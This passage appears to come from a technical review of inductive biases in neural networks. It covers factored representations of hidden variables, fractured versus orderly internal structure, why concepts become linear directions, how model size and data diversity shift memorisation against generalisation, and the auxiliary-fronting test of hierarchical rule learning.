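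Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, provides another way to read the table. It defines a concept as a set of words together with all the attributes they share, such that no other word has all of those attributes. Dog and cat with "moves" form one concept, and dog with "moves" and "barks" forms a narrower one inside it. The four-organism table contains eight concepts, counting the one that includes every word and the one that includes none. Together they form a lattice, an arrangement in which a concept can lie inside several broader ones. In principle, researchers could build such a lattice from a model like BERT by having it fill in the missing word for each attribute. Each concept would have a list of attributes, even if people had no name for it. However, the lattice doesn't include a strength for each concept, so researchers can't use it to predict which concepts a network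 will learn first.

### Computation beyond co-occurrence

Tables of word pairs miss any rule that depends on several words jointly. In the three-bit process from earlier, neither of the first two bits alone changes the odds of the third, so a table of pairs shows no pattern. A table with a row for each whole context contains the rule, but only for contexts that occur in the training data. If training adjusts every context vector freely, a context that never occurred has no useful vector. Jin and Rinard's transformer wrote correct programs for most new pairs of grids, so it must have learned some way of computing context vectors that these theories leave out.

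Like a distinction found by a probe, a distinction in the vectors may play no part in the model's predictions. Researchers can test this by removing the distinction. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined a unit that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words, such as "tree". Disabling this unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, the measure used for the losses above. The model had spread the distinction over many units, so testing single units would have made an important distinction look useless. The right test is to remove a whole direction from the activations.

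*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used interventions to study how models learn to avoid a name that the text has already repeated. After "Nina and Omar cooked dinner, and then Omar thanked", for example, the next word should be "Nina". At one stage of training, the models did worse than chance because they tended to copy the repeated name. Around the time their performance recovered, one attention head began to strongly lower that name's probability. In a fully trained model with 160 million parameters, replacing this head's output with its average reduced the preference for the right name, measured as a difference in scores, from 3.79 to 1.13. In a model with a billion parameters, the preference fell from 3.23 to 1.63. Even then, both models chose the right name more often than not, so other parts of the network must contribute.

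Nina and Omar could be replaced by any two names, so a table of which names occur together wouldn't help with this task. The models had to learn a rule about positions and repetition, and they learned to copy before they learned when not to copy. The singular values of a co-occurrence table don't predict that order. Explaining it requires looking at how the parts of the network develop.

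## The preference for representing hidden factors separately

Several hidden variables can affect a text at once. A diary entry, for example, may depend on the weather and on whether the writer had the day off. A model could use a joint representation, with a probability for every combination, such as rain on a day off. It could also use a factored representation, with separate probabilities for rain and for a day off. The variables it separates are called factors.

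### What each representation costs

A probability distribution over d values takes d − 1 numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1. A factored representation needs d − 1 numbers for each factor. A joint representation treats every combination as a value of one large variable, so it needs the product of all the d's, minus 1. With three values per factor, the costs are:

| Number of factors | Joint | Factored |
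|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

Representing the factors separately loses no accuracy only if they remain independent given the text. Suppose a whole week is either wet or dry, and the writer is either on holiday or at work all week, with the four combinations equally likely. Monday's entry mentions an umbrella, which depends only on the weather, and an alarm clock, which depends only on whether the writer is working. A reader can update the two estimates separately and multiply them to get the exact probability of any combination.

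Now suppose the writer gardens on every dry day of a holiday and on no other day, and Monday's entry reveals only that the writer didn't garden. This rules out a dry holiday and leaves the other three combinations equally likely, so the chances of dry weather and of a holiday are each 1/3. The writer certainly won't garden on Tuesday, but a reader who kept only the two separate estimates would multiply them and put the chance of gardening at 1/9.

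Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, state the condition exactly. In the earlier notation, T(x) is token x's table of joint probabilities and η is the belief state. The factors are conditionally independent if every token's table is a tensor product of one table per factor, which means that its entries are all the products of entries from the separate tables. With two factors, and leaving out the final division, the update is then

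(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x)) = η₁T₁(x) ⊗ η₂T₂(x)

where ⊗ stands for the tensor product. A belief state that starts as a product remains one, so a model can update each factor separately without losing anything. Factors may even influence one another, as long as the influence passes through the visible text. If holidays tend to end after an entry that mentions an umbrella, the reader sees the umbrella and can allow for it.

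Shai and colleagues propose that transformers have an inductive bias towards representing each factor in its own subspace (a set of directions) at right angles to the others, even when a joint representation would be more accurate. They call this the factored world hypothesis.

### Five processes behind 432 tokens

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues ran five random processes side by side. Three were versions of Mess3, the three-state process from the earlier belief-state experiments. The other two were Bloch Walks, which produce one of four symbols at each step. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate a Bloch Walk, but two numbers are enough to summarise its past, as with Mess3.

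At each step, the five processes produced one symbol each, called a sub-token. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations became a single token with its own number. The model was a four-layer transformer trained only to predict the next token. It was given no labels showing that sub-tokens existed or which tokens shared them.

Linear regression on the model's final residual stream recovered the states of all five processes. A joint representation also contains the separate estimates, so Shai and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to tell the two forms apart. They counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation. The predicted count was 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. The count for the activations started at about 100 and settled at 11.

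The preference for the factored form also appeared in models with 480 numbers per vector, so it probably was not caused by a lack of space in the main model. That model's vectors contained only 120 numbers, too few for the full joint representation. Longer sequences made no meaningful difference.

To find each factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied one process's sub-tokens while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they shared few directions. This count doesn't show that the subspaces were at right angles, because two lines that cross at 30 degrees also span two dimensions. But a direct measure of overlap fell sharply during training for the two main directions of every pair of factors.

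The separation was already present in the token embedding, the table of vectors that the model looks up before its first layer. This table started out random, but after training it varied in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to encode the sub-tokens separately (two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process). The main directions sorted the tokens by their sub-tokens.

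In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the sub-token from one process affected how the next behaved. The factors were no longer independent, but they were still conditionally independent because each token revealed all five sub-tokens. The activations again settled at about 10 dimensions.

### Noise and missing text

In all these cases the factored form was both accurate and compact. Shai and colleagues then made it inaccurate by replacing some of the tokens with random ones. A reader can't tell which tokens are genuine, and each token is evidence about either all five processes or none of them. The estimates of the five processes therefore become linked, as those of the weather and the holiday did after the entry without gardening.

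Shai and colleagues tried noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the activations first fell to around 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, they ended up almost the same as without noise. With 10% or more, the model gradually added dimensions and recovered some of the information that the factored form loses. Even at 50%, its final pattern of variation looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one. They describe the factored form as an attractor that models reach quickly and leave only under sustained pressure from the loss.

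*Beliefs in feedback*, the study of processes that influence each other, provides further evidence. In one experiment, up to five agents passed messages around a circle. With five, a joint representation would need 124 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation, about 11 times as many as a factored one. The transformer's activations came within one dimension of the factored figure. In the two-process experiment, replacing the model's belief about one process moved its forecasts about 98% of the way to those that fit the new belief. Such edits did not work for every process tested.

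The same study removed one agent's actions from the text. In theory, this raises the number of dimensions needed for exact prediction from 8 to about 22, because without those actions the reader's beliefs about the two agents become linked. The trained models used 16 dimensions on average with the full text and 27 with the incomplete text, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. Ordinary writing leaves out most of what happens, so conditional independence probably fails often in real text. A language model may therefore need to track some variables jointly, even if it has a preference for separating them.

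### Where the preference might come from

The noise experiment tests inductive bias only indirectly, because the factored form fits noisy data less well than the joint form and the models eventually moved away from it. The large models trained without noise are a more direct test, because they had the capacity for either representation and both would have allowed perfect prediction.

However, part of that result may follow from accurate prediction alone. If the factors are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is a sum of five terms, one per sub-token, and producing all such sums takes at most 12 dimensions. Marconato and colleagues' theorem then implies that any accurate model would have a similar low-dimensional structure in the part of its final vector that affects its predictions, ignoring a rescaling step before the output.

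The theorem doesn't fix the angles between the subspaces, and it allows a model to keep extra information that has no effect on the next token. The near-right angles and the absence of many extra dimensions are therefore better evidence of an inductive bias than the recovery of the five factors.

Another possible explanation for the early fall to 10 dimensions under noise is that the model learned the easiest statistics first. Each Mess3 sub-token occurs in 144 of the 432 tokens, while a particular pair of sub-tokens from two of these processes occurs in only 48. If gradient descent learns the patterns with the most support first, as in the simpler networks above, the model should learn about individual processes before the links between them. The noise-free run also fits this explanation, since its activations first dropped below 10 dimensions and then rose to 11 while the loss kept falling.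 The model may simply have been learning patterns in order of strength and passed through the factored stage on the way.

A preference of this kind would come from the path the optimiser takes during training rather than from the transformer architecture. It would still count as inductive bias in the broad sense, but it might disappear with a different optimiser or longer training. Researchers could test this with processes in which two factors predict the next token together but not individually, as in the three-bit process. If a model still began with separate estimates of the factors, the ease of learning them couldn't be the reason.

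Other architectures show the preference too, but less strongly than transformers. Shai and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the five independent processes without noise. A simple recurrent network with vectors of 32 numbers matched the transformers, with 10 dimensions accounting for about 95% of the variation. With 64 numbers, it used about 16 dimensions, and an LSTM with 32 numbers also spread its activations over more dimensions than the factored form requires. A recurrent network large enough for the joint representation still came much closer to the factored one. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the differences come from the architectures or from how training unfolds in each.

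All of these networks learned from artificial processes that researchers had built from separate parts. The state of each process corresponded exactly to the probabilities of its next sub-token, so the results, like those of the original Mess3 experiment, can't show whether a model also separates information that matters only for later tokens.

For real text, the right factors may not be clear. *Beliefs in feedback* proves that any process producing two streams of symbols can be described as two agents reacting to each other. The description saves dimensions only if the agents are simple enough, and the same process may have several such descriptions. It is an open question which one a transformer would learn.

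### A perfect picture from a disorderly network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reach a much less encouraging conclusion about gradient descent in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Plotting a single neuron's activity at every position also gives a picture, which makes it easy to see how the network builds its output.

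The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. Kumar and colleagues converted it to a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

The two networks were very different internally. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the picture.

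Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles the skull's two matching sides with separate machinery, and entangled, because features that should vary independently interfere with one another. Since looking at individual neurons could have missed a tidy structure along other directions, they also plotted the principal components, which looked only slightly more orderly. Changing the weights in random directions still distorted the trained network's skull but produced meaningful changes in the original.

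Their evidence from language models is more tentative. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that it had separate procedures for the two cases, but a single unreliable procedure could also have produced these errors. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean that it had unified the procedures or only that it had learned to handle more cases.

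The comparison with Picbreeder also has limits, some of which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They tested simple networks on one picture at a time and don't know what would happen with many pictures. A single skull contains no evidence that mouths can open or that eyes can close separately, so the training data did little to favor separating these features. The Picbreeder skull descended from a long line of pictures that people had selected, and symmetry had appeared in that line well before anything resembled a skull.

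### Do the two findings conflict?

The findings don't conflict, because Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces disorder, and Shai and colleagues don't claim that it never does. Their experiments also used different kinds of data. The five processes varied independently across an enormous number of sequences, so a model could learn which parts of the tokens belonged together, whereas the skull never varied.

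They also measured different things. Shai and colleagues studied how a model's activations encode its estimates of hidden variables, while Kumar and colleagues focused mainly on how a model computes its output. A network could store two estimates in separate subspaces and still calculate each one with many special-case rules. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found something like this in Othello-GPT. A linear probe can easily read the board state from the model's activations, but the model appears to update the board with many local rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied.

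A more informative experiment would train a network on many skulls whose mouths and eyes vary independently, then check whether a few weights control each feature. Another would leave some of the 432 tokens out of most of the training data and test whether a transformer could learn to use each one from only a few examples, as it should if it has separated the five factors.

Research on these questions is at an early stage. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes orderly representations as rare among those that solve a given problem, and predicts that ordinary training will therefore miss them. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an additional training objective to encourage regular representations, and notes that nobody yet has a mechanistic understanding of when fractured ones arise.

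### Why concepts become directions

The experiments with five processes concern how a model separates hidden factors. A related puzzle is why a single concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. For example, the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the same direction as those for "man" and "woman".

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations, using a simplified model of text in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next token and the context reveals some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" reveals that the next word is about royalty, but not whether it refers to a man or a woman.

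One explanation comes from the odds. In any context with final vector f, the logarithm of the odds of "king" against "queen" is

f · (g(king) − g(queen))

where g gives the stored vector for a token. Suppose that, in every context that leaves the sex open, these odds equal those of "man" against "woman". The two differences then have the same dot product with every such f, so they must agree in all the directions that these contexts span. This would happen if sex were independent of the other concepts. Jiang and colleagues accept that the condition is too strict for real language, where a ruler is more likely to be a man than a nurse is.

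The other explanation depends on gradient descent. In a context that makes the sex certain, one word of each pair, such as "king" and "queen", should have a probability of nearly zero, and a model can only approach zero by continually widening the gap between the two words' scores. Earlier research on classifiers showed that gradient descent then turns the weights towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. That direction is the same for "man" and "woman" as for "king" and "queen", so the differences between the paired words' vectors become parallel. The proof covers only a simplified part of the training problem, and for this step it keeps the context vectors fixed.

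*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) uses the term "implicit bias" for such preferences, which come from the training objective and algorithm without anyone adding them deliberately.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found that the vector differences for each concept were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 (1 means exactly parallel), even though they chose the links between concepts at random. The directions for different concepts tended to be nearly at right angles. In Llama-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with the corresponding difference between words than with unrelated concepts, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

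More recent work supports the idea that directions are meaningful units in large models. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same directions if language models build their representations from a fixed set. About 70% of the directions from a small autoencoder had matches in all five of the larger ones. Between autoencoders trained on different kinds of text, the overlap was 26% to 59%, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This agreement is considerable, but many directions still depend on the autoencoder or the text.

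A single direction suits a yes-or-no concept, but other concepts need more than one dimension. The months, for example, have to form a loop for December to be as close to January as to November, and a loop takes at least two dimensions. Jiang and colleagues recognise that abstract concepts may not fit in one dimension. Shai and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that found multidimensional structures in language models, including one by Gurnee and colleagues on counting and one by Kantamneni and Tegmark on addition.

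Their own factors also occupy about two dimensions each. Within a factor's subspace, contexts with similar futures have similar vectors, so the angle between two vectors is informative. A sparse autoencoder could split such a subspace into many directions, none of which would correspond to the hidden variable as a whole.

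## Model size and data: storing facts or forming categories

Representing hidden factors separately saves a model from storing every combination of their values. Similarly, forming categories can save it from storing every fact. A model trained on text about many organisms could learn each organism's properties one by one, or it could learn which category each organism belongs to and which properties go with each category. Both approaches reproduce the facts in the text, but they can lead to different predictions about facts the text leaves out, such as whether something newly discovered about robins is also true of sparrows.

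### Counting what a category saves

Take a tree that splits in two at three levels and ends in eight entities. It has seven internal nodes: one at the top, two in the middle, and four at the bottom, each with a pair of entities below it. Suppose that every node carries two properties, which all the entities below it inherit. Each entity then has six properties, so a full list contains 48 entity–property pairs. Someone who knew the tree would need only the 14 properties attached to nodes and the place of each of the eight entities, which makes 22 items. The saving grows with the size of the tree:

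| Levels | Entities | Pairs in a full list | Node properties plus places in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 14 + 8 = 22 |
| 5 | 32 | 320 | 62 + 32 = 94 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 | 2,046 + 1,024 = 3,070 |

The saving depends on how regular the data is. If the entities' properties were random, there would be no tree to learn. When there is a tree, each exception to it adds an item to the shorter description and reduces the saving.

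The list and the tree agree about all 48 facts. Suppose the text also contains a new property of one entity, but no information about whether its partner has it. The list gives no reason to expect that the partner does, while the tree gives some, because the two entities share all their other properties. The new property could still be unique to the first entity. In Jin and Rinard's terms, whether the partner has it is a free outcome, so a model's prediction reveals its inductive bias.

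### Invented facts in ordinary training text

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) used this eight-entity tree to test real language models. They named the entities and properties with pronounceable non-words, such as "bisder" and "ruper" for entities and "chubbles bragely" for a property, so the models could not have any prior knowledge of them. The sentences linked entities to properties in 30 phrasings and never named a category.

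They added these sentences to the continued training of two openly available model families, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion and 7 billion). For 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in each batch contained invented facts, and the rest came from the models' original training text. Because the invented sequences were short, they made up only about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

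Besides the 48 shared facts, the text gave one entity an extra property, the probe property, and withheld it from that entity's partner, the target. Each of the other six entities had an extra property of its own, which served as a control. If a model extends facts within a category, it should give the probe property a higher probability than the controls after the target's name. The measure of this is

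induction advantage = average over phrasings of [log p(probe property | target) − average of log p(control property | target)]

A score of zero means no preference, and a score of log 2 means the probe property is twice as probable as a typical control. To keep the comparison fair, Sobotka and colleagues supplied the verb and compared only the adverbs that could follow, such as "bragely" and "rourly" after "ruper chubbles". The competing adverbs had the same number of tokens, and 10 of the 12 test phrasings did not appear in training.

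In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probe property spread to the target more strongly than the controls did, although the models remained more confident about facts stated in the training text. Removing the shared properties from that text eliminated the difference between the probe property and the controls, so the models must have used the shared properties to group the entities.

Sobotka and colleagues call this spreading "correct" induction because it follows the tree. But nothing in the text establishes that the target has the probe property. The target's name and that property never occur together, so a model that matched the text perfectly would never continue the name with the property. Next-token prediction therefore slightly penalises the behaviour that the induction advantage measures.

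The tree also appeared in the models' activations. Sobotka and colleagues took the vectors for the eight entity names from a middle layer and grouped them with a method that repeatedly pairs the most similar clusters. The method recovered the whole tree for OLMo 2 1B and came close for Pythia 160M, but failed on both models before they were given the invented facts. It always produces a balanced tree with two branches at each node, so only the placement of the entities is evidence that the models had learned the tree. There are 315 ways to arrange eight entities in such a tree, so a random grouping would rarely be correct. Each published tree comes from a single run, but over three runs the average similarity between two entities also rose with the number of levels they shared, as Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts.

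### What earlier and later training change

Sobotka and colleagues trained models on the same invented facts at the same learning rate, starting from checkpoints (saved versions of a model from various points in its training) that ranged from untrained to fully trained. With a few exceptions, models that had already been trained on more ordinary text had a larger induction advantage.

The earlier text contained none of the invented entities, so it could not have supplied the categories. It may have given the models an acquired bias, a general tendency to treat things alike if they share properties. Alternatively, the younger models may still have been learning English and so learned less from sentences about the tree.

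When the invented sentences about the tree stopped after step 5,000, both the models' recall of individual facts and their preference for the target's category faded within a few hundred steps. Ordinary text about birds never stops so abruptly, but knowledge of a category that a corpus mentions in only one place might fade in the same way.

In another experiment, models learned one tree and then a second, in which the same entity names were in different groups and had new properties. The old grouping faded during the second stage, but these models ended with a smaller induction advantage for the new tree than models that had learned only the new tree, with the same amount of training on it. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that traces of the old categories remained in the entity vectors.

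The models could also apply the learned categories to new facts in a prompt. The researchers trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties alone and introduced the probe and control properties only in the prompt. After a few repetitions, both models extended the probe property to the partner of the entity that had it.

When a prompt grouped the entities differently from the training text, the model followed the prompt's grouping after enough repetitions. We would expect this if the model treated the prompt as newer evidence, but it also means a misleading prompt can override categories the model has learned correctly.

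### Why larger models might generalise less

The induction advantage grew with more earlier training, but with the same invented text it shrank as model size increased. The drop was clearest between the smallest and largest models of each family. Sobotka and colleagues propose that larger models memorise individual facts so quickly that they gain little from learning the categories. Smaller models would benefit more from shared structure because they memorise separate facts more slowly.

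A lack of storage space can't be the reason. Choosing one of 14 properties takes fewer than four bits, so 48 such choices take fewer than 200. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* that small transformers trained on random binary sequences could store about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, even the smallest Pythia model would have room for at least 35 million bits. The rest of its training text competes for this space, but the invented facts need hardly any of it, so the explanation has to be speed.

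To test this explanation, Sobotka and colleagues tracked how fast Pythia models of different sizes memorised the facts. Larger models memorised faster and had a smaller induction advantage over the first 1,000 steps. These results fit the explanation but don't show that fast memorising caused the weak generalising, since something else that varies with size could have affected both. For example, each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, and developers commonly choose lower rates for larger models.

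The first 1,000 steps are also a long time in this experiment because every batch stated every shared fact, so each model had been trained on each one at least 1,000 times by then. A large model could have formed the categories early and partly lost them again, and the average would not show it.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, observed this kind of rise and fall in very small transformers. In one of their artificial languages, any of 50 words in one category could precede any of 50 words in another, and each allowed pair occurred at most once in the training data. The largest of three models had clearly learned the categories by step 300, the middle one by step 400 and the smallest by step 550. But with much longer training, the largest model also lost more of what it had learned about the categories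 than the other two did.

They used a second language to measure this loss in bits. Its sentences combined words from six categories of ten words each, and half of the possible combinations of the five main categories appeared in training. Knowing the categories, but not which combinations had appeared, would save 14.51 bits per sentence compared with guessing every word at random. Early in training, all three models approached this figure on both familiar and new sentences. The smallest model stayed there. The larger ones began to learn which combinations the training text contained and followed the underlying rule less closely, so they saved more bits on familiar sentences and fewer on new ones.

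These networks were tiny and trained on many repetitions of a small data set, without the usual measures against memorising. Their results still suggest that a larger model may learn categories sooner and lose them later in training, which would be consistent with a lower average for the larger Pythia models. Measurements after the first ten or 100 steps could show whether the larger models form the categories and then lose them, or never form them.

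### Timing the two processes

Arithmetic provides a more direct test of whether learning is a race between memorising and generalising. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime. For example, 3 divided by 5 modulo 7 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The models were trained on half of all possible divisions, so they could either memorise those answers or learn a rule that also gave the other half.

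To time memorising on its own, Song and Ye replaced the answers with random ones, which no rule can predict. The time this took depended on how much of the model's estimated storage capacity the answers would fill. If f is this fraction, the number of passes through the data was roughly

12.07 × exp(11.11 f)

A model with ten times the necessary capacity would need about 37 passes, and one with two and a half times the necessary capacity would need about 1,030.

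Learning the real rule also took less time in larger models, but this time fell less steeply with size than memorisation time did. Small models therefore learned the rule before they could have memorised the answers, even when they had enough capacity to memorise them all. Above a certain size, models memorised the training answers first and gave correct answers to new divisions only later, a delay known as grokking. The size at which the two measured times were equal was correlated with the size at which this delay began, though the two sizes consistently differed.

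This supports the idea that size can change which solution a network reaches first. But the formula doesn't fit the invented facts well. They would fill almost none of any Pythia model's capacity, so size should hardly have affected how fast the models memorised them. Competition with the ordinary training text may explain the difference. Song and Ye's larger models also learned the rule eventually, so a model that memorises first can still generalise later.

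Fast memorising doesn't always go with weak categories either. Nguyen and colleagues found that after transformers had memorised one set of random sequences, they memorised a second, unrelated set faster. If earlier training on ordinary text has a similar effect, the more mature checkpoints should also have memorised the invented facts faster, yet they formed stronger categories. Memorising speed alone would then be a poor explanation for the effect of model size.

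### When larger models generalise better

In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), size had the opposite effect to the one Sobotka and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues started with a simplified network that learns several tasks at once, each made up of features of different strengths. They proved that a network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest utility, where

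utility = how often the task occurs × strength of the feature

For example, suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and in both tasks the features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of only 0.05. A network with room for four features should use all four for the common task. It needs room for a fifth before it can learn anything about the rare task, however much data it is trained on.

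Training adds a second difficulty, because a network has to retain what it learns about a rare task between examples. In small networks, updates for the common tasks kept erasing what the network had just learned about the rare one. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks caused only weak updates, and knowledge of the rare task could accumulate.

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with two artificial tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies. In one task, the model had to compare two tokens by their positions in a hidden ordering of 100 tokens, which was the latent variable. The other task was modular addition. Each task had 10,000 possible questions, half of which appeared in training.

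Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and answered more of the unseen questions correctly. In the neurons most involved in the comparison task, updates from ordinary text interfered noticeably with the task in a model with 20 million parameters but hardly at all in one with a billion. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorising can support generalising, because a model that retains examples longer can combine more of them into a rule.

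How often facts appear in training may explain much of the disagreement. Sobotka and colleagues put their facts in every batch because, in preliminary tests where the facts appeared less often, the models failed to memorise even the training facts. A small model can hardly form a category from facts it keeps forgetting, so larger models may have an advantage only for rare categories.

The two studies also tested different kinds of generalisation. The hidden ordering determines the right answer for every new pair of tokens, but the tree doesn't determine whether the target has the probe property. A large model could therefore do well on the first test and poorly on the second just by following the evidence in both cases.

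### More varied data

Whether a model memorises or generalises also depends on how many different cases it has seen. In the classic experiment, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023) trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs. Each output was a weighted sum of eight input numbers, plus noise. The eight weights were hidden and stayed the same throughout a sequence. The weights for all the training sequences came from a fixed collection, whose size the researchers varied.

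The two possible strategies are easy to compare with one weight instead of eight. Suppose the collection contains only the weights 1 and 3, and a new sequence begins by pairing the input 1 with the output 5 and the input 2 with the output 10. For an input of 3, a model that has memorised the collection will use the nearer weight, 3, and predict 9, while a model that allows for any weight will predict close to 15. No strategy does better than memorising on the training sequences.

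The transformers behaved like the memorising strategy when the collection was small, but with larger collections they moved towards ridge regression, the best strategy when any set of weights is possible. The change came between 16,384 and 32,768 sets of weights. Below that point, training on more sequences from the same collection made the models memorise more, while above it, more sequences made them generalise better, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

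In a small transformer, adding layers or lengthening the vectors raised the turning point, so the model needed more varied data before it generalised. Lengthening the vectors had no such effect in a larger transformer. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, lowered the turning point but made the predictions less accurate.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such results as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat training as a Bayesian comparison of the two strategies, with a prior that favours the simpler one. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds of memorising against generalising is

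γ N^(1 − α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. The parameter β sets how heavily complexity counts. They fitted α, β and γ to the behaviour of trained transformers.

Early in training, N is small and the penalty on the memorising strategy outweighs its lower loss, so the model generalises. As evidence accumulates, the lower loss can outweigh the penalty. More varied data increase the penalty, because there is more to memorise, and shrink the difference in loss. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would quadruple the time before memorising took over. With only three fitted numbers, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well in three kinds of task, with an average R² of 0.97 for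 regression.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about the effect of very long training on varied data. In their experiments with a simpler task, guessing the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far, even models trained on many urns drifted slowly towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift above their turning point, even when they trained a small transformer for four times as long, though no finite experiment can rule out a later one.

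Wider networks memorised more in these experiments as well, and the fitted complexity penalty was weaker for them. This agrees with the effect of size on the invented facts, but the weaker penalty doesn't explain that effect, because the penalty was estimated from how much the networks memorised.

The trade-off suggests another reading of those results. On the 48 shared facts, the list and the tree predict the text equally well, so a preference for simplicity should favour the tree however long training lasts. But extending the extra properties to other entities raises the loss, so a large model might keep the tree and still learn that the probe property belongs to one entity alone. Clustering the activations of the largest models would help test this, since the published trees come from Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B.

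A more general limitation is that the tree was small and regular. Sobotka and colleagues expect that noise and exceptions would weaken the spread of properties rather than reverse it, but they did not test this, or the effect of increasing model size and data together. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that the effect of size would change with more complex data. They trained models on networks of facts and tested them on missing facts that followed from the others, much as "grandfather" follows from two steps of "father". After long training, medium-sized models did best and larger ones overfitted, though the larger ones could match them if training stopped early enough. The best size also grew with the complexity of the network. Eight entities may have been too few for categories to be of much use to a model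 with billions of parameters.

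## What a model extrapolates when its data fit several rules

The most direct way to measure a learner's inductive bias is to train it on examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it where the rules disagree. The experiment with the invented taxonomy did this by withholding a property from one entity. Linguists have used such tests for decades, and their standard example is how English speakers turn statements into yes-or-no questions.

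### Which auxiliary moves to the front?

To turn "The cat does sleep" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary (the helping verb, here "does") to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, the speaker has to choose one. The linear rule is to move the first one. The hierarchical rule is to move the one that belongs to the main verb, which requires knowing how the words group into phrases.

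| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The cat does sleep. | Does the cat sleep? | Does the cat sleep? |
| The cat does chase the dogs that don't bark. | Does the cat chase the dogs that don't bark? | Does the cat chase the dogs that don't bark? |
| The cat that doesn't bite does sleep. | Doesn't the cat that bite does sleep? | Does the cat that doesn't bite sleep? |

A learner who has seen only the first two kinds of question can't tell which rule is right. In the third statement, the clause "that doesn't bite" puts another auxiliary before the main one, so the two rules give different questions. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions of this kind yet all learn the hierarchical rule, so they must be born with a preference for rules based on structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

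McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, put neural networks in the child's position. The networks read statements built from a 75-word vocabulary and either copied each one or turned it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. The copying task included all three kinds of statement, but the training questions came only from the first two. The researchers then had the networks turn statements of the third kind into questions. The first word of each question, nearly always one of the statement's two auxiliaries, showed which rule the network had followed.

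LSTMs typically chose the main auxiliary no more than 5% of the time. GRUs, a similar type of recurrent network often used interchangeably with LSTMs, chose it 78% of the time with one form of attention and 17% with another. A GRU keeps its running summary within fixed limits, while part of an LSTM's summary can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words. McCoy and colleagues found that these limits affected which rule the networks followed, even though the limits have no obvious connection to grammar. Adding them to the LSTM raised its rate of choosing the main auxiliary from 5% to 43%, and removing them from the GRU lowered its rate from 78% to 54%.

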